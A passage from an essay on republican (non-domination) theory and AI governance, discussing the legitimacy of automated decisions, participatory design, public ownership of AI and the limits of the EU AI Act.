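As a remedy, Maas and van den Hoven recommend what the political theorist Langdon Winner called political ergonomics, the study of how well a technology fits the society that uses it. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum designed a card-sized computer that would let people shop and bank under digital pseudonyms. Winner admired the aim but objected that Chaum assumed privacy serves freedom and freedom serves democracy. A designer who wants citizens to take part in every decision might build something different from one who mainly wants to protect their civil liberties, so Winner wanted the choice between these aims settled before anyone built the machine.

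### Is a lawful system legitimate?

Maas and van den Hoven leave open whether provenance is more than lawfulness. They suggest that a system complying with the EU's AI Act would get its status from the Act, and so from the European Union. But they also mention critics who think industry had too much influence on the Act, and that influence would matter little if lawfulness were enough. They add that authority can come from outside the law, as it did for Martin Luther King, who was never formally elected to represent anyone.

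The Dutch childcare benefits system shows why provenance has to mean more than lawfulness to support a republican argument. The tax authority had an official mandate, and anyone could trace the system to it, but parents could not control what the system did to them. Husbands in Victorian England also had clear legal authority over their wives, from a Parliament that no woman could vote for. A traceable origin shows people where to complain, but they also need some influence over whoever holds the power.

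King's example carries a different risk, because his authority came from the people who accepted him as their representative. In Searle's account, acceptance is also what turns paper into money. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against judging automated decisions by whether people accept them. People can wrongly believe that an institution has a right to its power, as they did with the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light. Such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, which look objective and are often trade secrets. People also stop questioning institutions that they deal with every day, so a hospital's software could gain acceptance just because patients have got used to it.

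Stone and Mittelstadt agree with Maas that we should ask whether someone has the right to make a decision before we ask whether the decision is fair. Researchers who debate how a company should score people fairly have already conceded that the company may score them. But unlike Maas, Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers the law has already legitimated, such as the power to set loan conditions, need no further justification just because a computer is involved. If so, the bank in Maas's argument may already have all the authority it needs.

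They argue that automation needs fresh legitimation when it brings in a new party or changes an existing party's power. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of releasing defendants before trial. It gave its maker, the company Northpointe, influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state, and changed how judges reached their decisions. On this view, Himmelreich's point that AI adds no coercion is irrelevant, because defendants are now subject to a company that had no power over them before. The test also applies to part of Maas's loan example. If the bank buys its scoring software, the supplier is a new party, even though the bank is not.

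This test is more precise than provenance, but a republican must check its starting assumption before accepting it. If a law permits a bank to refuse loans but gives applicants no effective way to challenge a refusal, the bank's power is dominating even though it is old and lawful. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can justify most automated decisions, since people rarely understand the systems or have a choice about them. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, though they think some systems should be abolished instead. Pettit's account of non-domination also supports democratic authorisation.

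## What democratic control of AI would require

Maas's first remedies would have left most of the shapers' power in place. Their 2022 article on machine learning considers ending domination either by giving everyone equal power or by making the powerful answer for what they do. Maas dismisses equal power as unrealistic because everyone would have to be a developer, a deployer and an end-user at once, and few people have the knowledge or ambition for that. This takes equality very literally. Workers who form a union gain power over their employer without learning to run the company, and borrowers could in principle do the same with a bank. Maas's later proposals come closer to this kind of collective power.

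In the 2022 article, Maas instead recommended outside audits and design methods that consult the people affected. The audits should come from outside because a company that checks itself remains in control. In value-sensitive design, developers ask stakeholders what they value and build those values into the technology. Participatory design began in Scandinavia to give workers a say over new technology in their workplaces. Since an opaque system is hard to challenge after it makes a decision, Maas wanted people to challenge the developers' choices beforehand. A more varied group of testers might have noticed, for example, that Google's software classified people as gorillas. Maas conceded even then that value-sensitive design is vague about whom to consult.

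### Participation with teeth

By 2024 this vagueness had become the main problem. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that a developer's power stays as arbitrary as before if the developer controls the consultation. For example, a bank might invite ten borrowers to discuss its scoring system, but the bank chooses them, decides which of their suggestions are relevant and can stop inviting them whenever it likes. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this to a dictator who treats his subjects well when he feels like it, though they grant that developers are a milder case. They see the same weakness in voluntary ethics guidelines, which each company has an interest in ignoring even if all would be better off cooperating. The same is presumably true of consultation, since a company that skips it saves time and money.

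Voluntary consultation can still improve a product, and Maas and Moreno Inglés do not object to that aim. But they are interested in participation as a way to make people freer and more equal, and for this they use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which has eight rungs in three groups. At the bottom, the authorities educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. In the middle, which Arnstein calls tokenism, the authorities may ask for people's views but don't have to act on them. At the top, people share decisions with the authorities, take over some of them or control the whole process. Maas and Moreno Inglés think that only the top rungs make people freer and more equal. People on those rungs must also be able to refuse a system altogether, an option designers seldom offer.

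Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to give participation "teeth". Each design process would include an independent person or body trained in stakeholder inclusion, who would suggest whom to invite and check that the developers considered what they heard. The law would not specify who must attend, because even two hospitals in the same country may diagnose and treat patients differently. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and show how they used it, and participants who disagreed could contest the result.

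These rules would make it harder for the bank to pick friendly borrowers or quietly ignore the others. But the proposal doesn't specify who would appoint the independent person, who would hear a complaint or whether anyone could overrule the developers. If nobody could, the borrowers would still be on the middle rungs, even with the independent person in place. Maas's dissertation sets a higher standard, requiring that stakeholders be able to force developers to take their interests into account. A power to block a system until the developers had answered an objection would come closer to meeting it.

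But non-domination may not require the top of the ladder. A borrowers' council that could veto a scoring rule but usually left the managers alone would have real control, like the rider who rarely pulls the reins. And if ten borrowers controlled the process, they would gain power over every applicant who did not take part. Arnstein's ladder measures how much the participants decide, while a republican also has to ask whether everyone subject to the decision can challenge it.

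### Is participation worth the cost?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. One of his five objections is that this demand rests on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the argument, it begins with the assumption that participation is meant to make the use of AI legitimate. But participation takes money and time and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification of its own. It can be justified if an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively and involves them in a system of cooperation.

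Himmelreich denies that AI meets these conditions. He argues that AI is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as the courts and public administration, and that its pervasive effects come from underlying social structures. He also argues that it neither creates systems of cooperation nor draws people further into them. He concludes that the burden of broad participation is unjustified.

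Maas and Moreno Inglés dispute the claims about coercion and pervasive effects. They argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from the society that builds and uses it. For example, developers who choose a definition of fairness also influence how particular groups fare. This shows that design choices have social effects, but not that the effects are large enough to justify the burden.

Maas and Moreno Inglés's reply about coercion is more ambitious. They accept that a single application may add no new coercion. But hospitals, banks and courts have all adopted AI, so people in modern societies can no longer opt out of it, which the two regard as coercion in a broader sense.

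Maas and Moreno Inglés admit that they don't use "coercion" in its usual sense. Himmelreich has in mind an authority that can make people do something, such as pay taxes. Nobody can opt out of the effects of electricity or bookkeeping either, but it would be strange to say that bookkeeping coerces us. Maas and Moreno Inglés are describing dependence, which Lovett measures by exit costs. Their argument would be better if they kept the ordinary meaning of coercion and rejected Himmelreich's list of conditions. People who can neither avoid nor control a power have a reason to demand a say even when nobody coerces them.

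Himmelreich could still answer that courts and tax offices are already under democratic control, and that where this control fails we should repair it instead of adding another layer. He favours a deliberative approach to governing AI and wants to address the shortcomings of existing democratic institutions. Maas and Moreno Inglés present legally required participation as one way to do that, so the disagreement about public bodies is narrower than Himmelreich's title suggests. The disagreement is wider over private banks, whose lending policies voters control only through general laws.

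The two sides also agree that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable. Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer representatives of the affected groups, which is more practical but requires somebody to decide who is affected, a difficulty Maas acknowledges in the dissertation. If Cambridge Analytica swayed an American election, it affected not only the people whose data it took and the voters it targeted, but also everyone else who lived under the resulting government, and arguably people abroad. Maas answers that being affected is a matter of degree, and that a farmer in New Zealand is affected less than an American. That is plausible, but it does not settle how many representatives each group should have, or whether people as slightly affected as the farmer should have any.

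In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratization more broadly. They argue that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions, but acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means.

### Who owns AI, and who may innovate?

A legal right to participate would still leave companies free to decide what to propose, so Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to change who owns AI. They borrow Marx's idea that power depends on control of the means of production, which for AI include data, cables and above all computing power. Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon made deals worth two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023.

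Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss several alternatives without choosing one. Trebor Scholz proposes platform cooperatives, owned by their workers or by several groups of stakeholders. James Muldoon's "platform socialism" would divide digital assets among many associations, from local to global, and place each asset at the most local level possible. Decentralised autonomous organisations use blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, to organise voting and make their decisions more transparent.

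None of these guarantees that the people affected are in control. A bank that belongs to its borrowers could still turn away an applicant who is not yet a member. The Dutch tax authority was a public body, but this did not protect the parents. Muldoon's preference for small units is also hard to reconcile with the need for computing power, since a town can own a database but could hardly own the data centres needed to train a leading model. Maas and Moreno Inglés acknowledge that platform socialism still lacks a clear roadmap.

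But ownership matters in some cases. *Participatory AI* (2025), a set of case studies, describes farmers who share data with a start-up but do not own it, while larger farms receive a disproportionate share of the benefits.

On Wikipedia, by contrast, AI tools operate under a policy that the volunteer community has endorsed.

The dissertation's broader proposal is design for non-domination. Individual projects would include stakeholders, while laws and economic institutions would make sure their views counted. Maas traces digital domination to the freedom to innovate, so they also want the public to control innovation and put society's interests before profit. Maas notes that some republicans consider their ideal incompatible with capitalism, but would first try an "enlightened" capitalism in which businesses pursue the public interest. On republican grounds, good intentions cannot be enough,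 because a company that merely chooses to serve the public still has unchecked power over it. Maas does say the change would require drastic legal and economic reform.

Maas also criticizes venture capital, because private investors influence which AI systems get built. Giving governments sole control over that choice would risk domination by the state. Maas therefore suggests future research on associative democracy, in which citizens make many decisions from the bottom up, much like the citizens' associations in Maas's master's thesis. Maas leaves open how far regulation should limit people's freedom to innovate.

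Maas's comparison of AI with healthcare and the car industry makes the case for participation harder to defend. They say it would be incorrect to speak of domination in those sectors, where regulation of innovations is much stricter. But expert agencies do much of that regulating, and patients do not vote on new medicines. If expert approval is enough there, Maas needs to explain why AI also requires public participation. An agency could pass even Pettit's stricter test without a panel of stakeholders for every product, if it answered to the public through a legislature and a right of appeal.

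### Company secrets and majorities

Maas concedes that public control of AI may violate a company's intellectual property. The conflict is less severe if control does not require companies to publish their models. An auditor can inspect a model in confidence, and legislatures can attach conditions to the intellectual property rights they grant. Confidentiality means that applicants have to trust the auditor, but it can also make a system harder to game.

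A more serious objection is that a majority may use public control to dominate a minority. Suppose the Dutch tax authority had asked a representative panel of citizens whether nationality should count as a sign of fraud. Most of the panel would have been Dutch and might have said yes. The public would then have approved the system, but immigrant parents would have been no freer.

Pettit answers that democracy must also let people contest decisions before courts or other bodies that the majority does not control. An immigrant parent could then challenge the rule even after losing the vote. Maas also treats contestation as central to republican theory and recommends research on "contestability by design", which builds opportunities to object into a system. But a parent cannot contest discrimination that she cannot see, so the right to contest would work better if organisations could use it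 on behalf of a group and obtain the data they needed.

### What laws and projects offer

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Maas objected to the European Commission's draft because it let most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems and required outside assessment only for biometric ones. The Act adopted in 2024 largely kept this division. According to its recitals, providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and deployers "could" involve them when assessing a system's impact. Recitals introduce an EU law and help to interpret its binding articles, but they create no duties of their own.

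Maas also worries about the technical standards that define what the Act's requirements mean in practice. Private bodies write these standards, often with industry employees, so the companies partly regulate themselves. Writing the standards involves trade-offs between human rights, but the people who do it need a degree or industrial experience and no training in law or policy. If a panel of borrowers were set up only after the standards were in place, many of the important choices would already have been made.

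Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. From 2028, it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models. This is close to what Maas asked for in 2022, but it does not give the people affected by AI a say, and it would normally not cover a bank's scoring system or a tax office's fraud model.

Some projects give people influence without being legally required to. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects 131 documented projects in which affected people, their representatives or frontline workers could influence decisions about an AI system. Communities led 39 of them, but Mushkani classed only three as co-governance. People took part while the problem was being formulated in 85 projects, but during model training in 16 and model development in nine. For a republican, the low figures for technical work matter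 less than they might seem, because the decision whether to have a system at all comes at the start. Mushkani left out projects that gave participants no influence, so the collection cannot show how common real influence is.

*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 research papers that linked participation in AI design to social justice. In ten, participants and researchers mainly exchanged information to guide the design. Only five advocated or attempted partnerships with shared power. Projects without an explicit interest in justice probably share power even less. Participants also seldom came from organisations that their own communities ran. One exception was in San Diego, where residents organised to demand a role in designing and overseeing the city's technology. A group like that can refuse or negotiate, which is difficult for a person who attends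 a workshop alone. Participation can also bring extra work and emotional strain to the people it is meant to help.

The case studies in *Participatory AI* point to the same weakness that worries Maas and Moreno Inglés. In a manufacturing project, the researchers alone chose the technical methods, and across the cases participants' gains were fragile when they depended on a technology provider's goodwill. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that participation tends to feel tokenistic when it begins after others have fixed the goals and the data. It proposes giving residents enforceable standing instead of optional engagement. With such standing, the ten borrowers could object to the bank's scoring system even if the bank had never invited them to take part.
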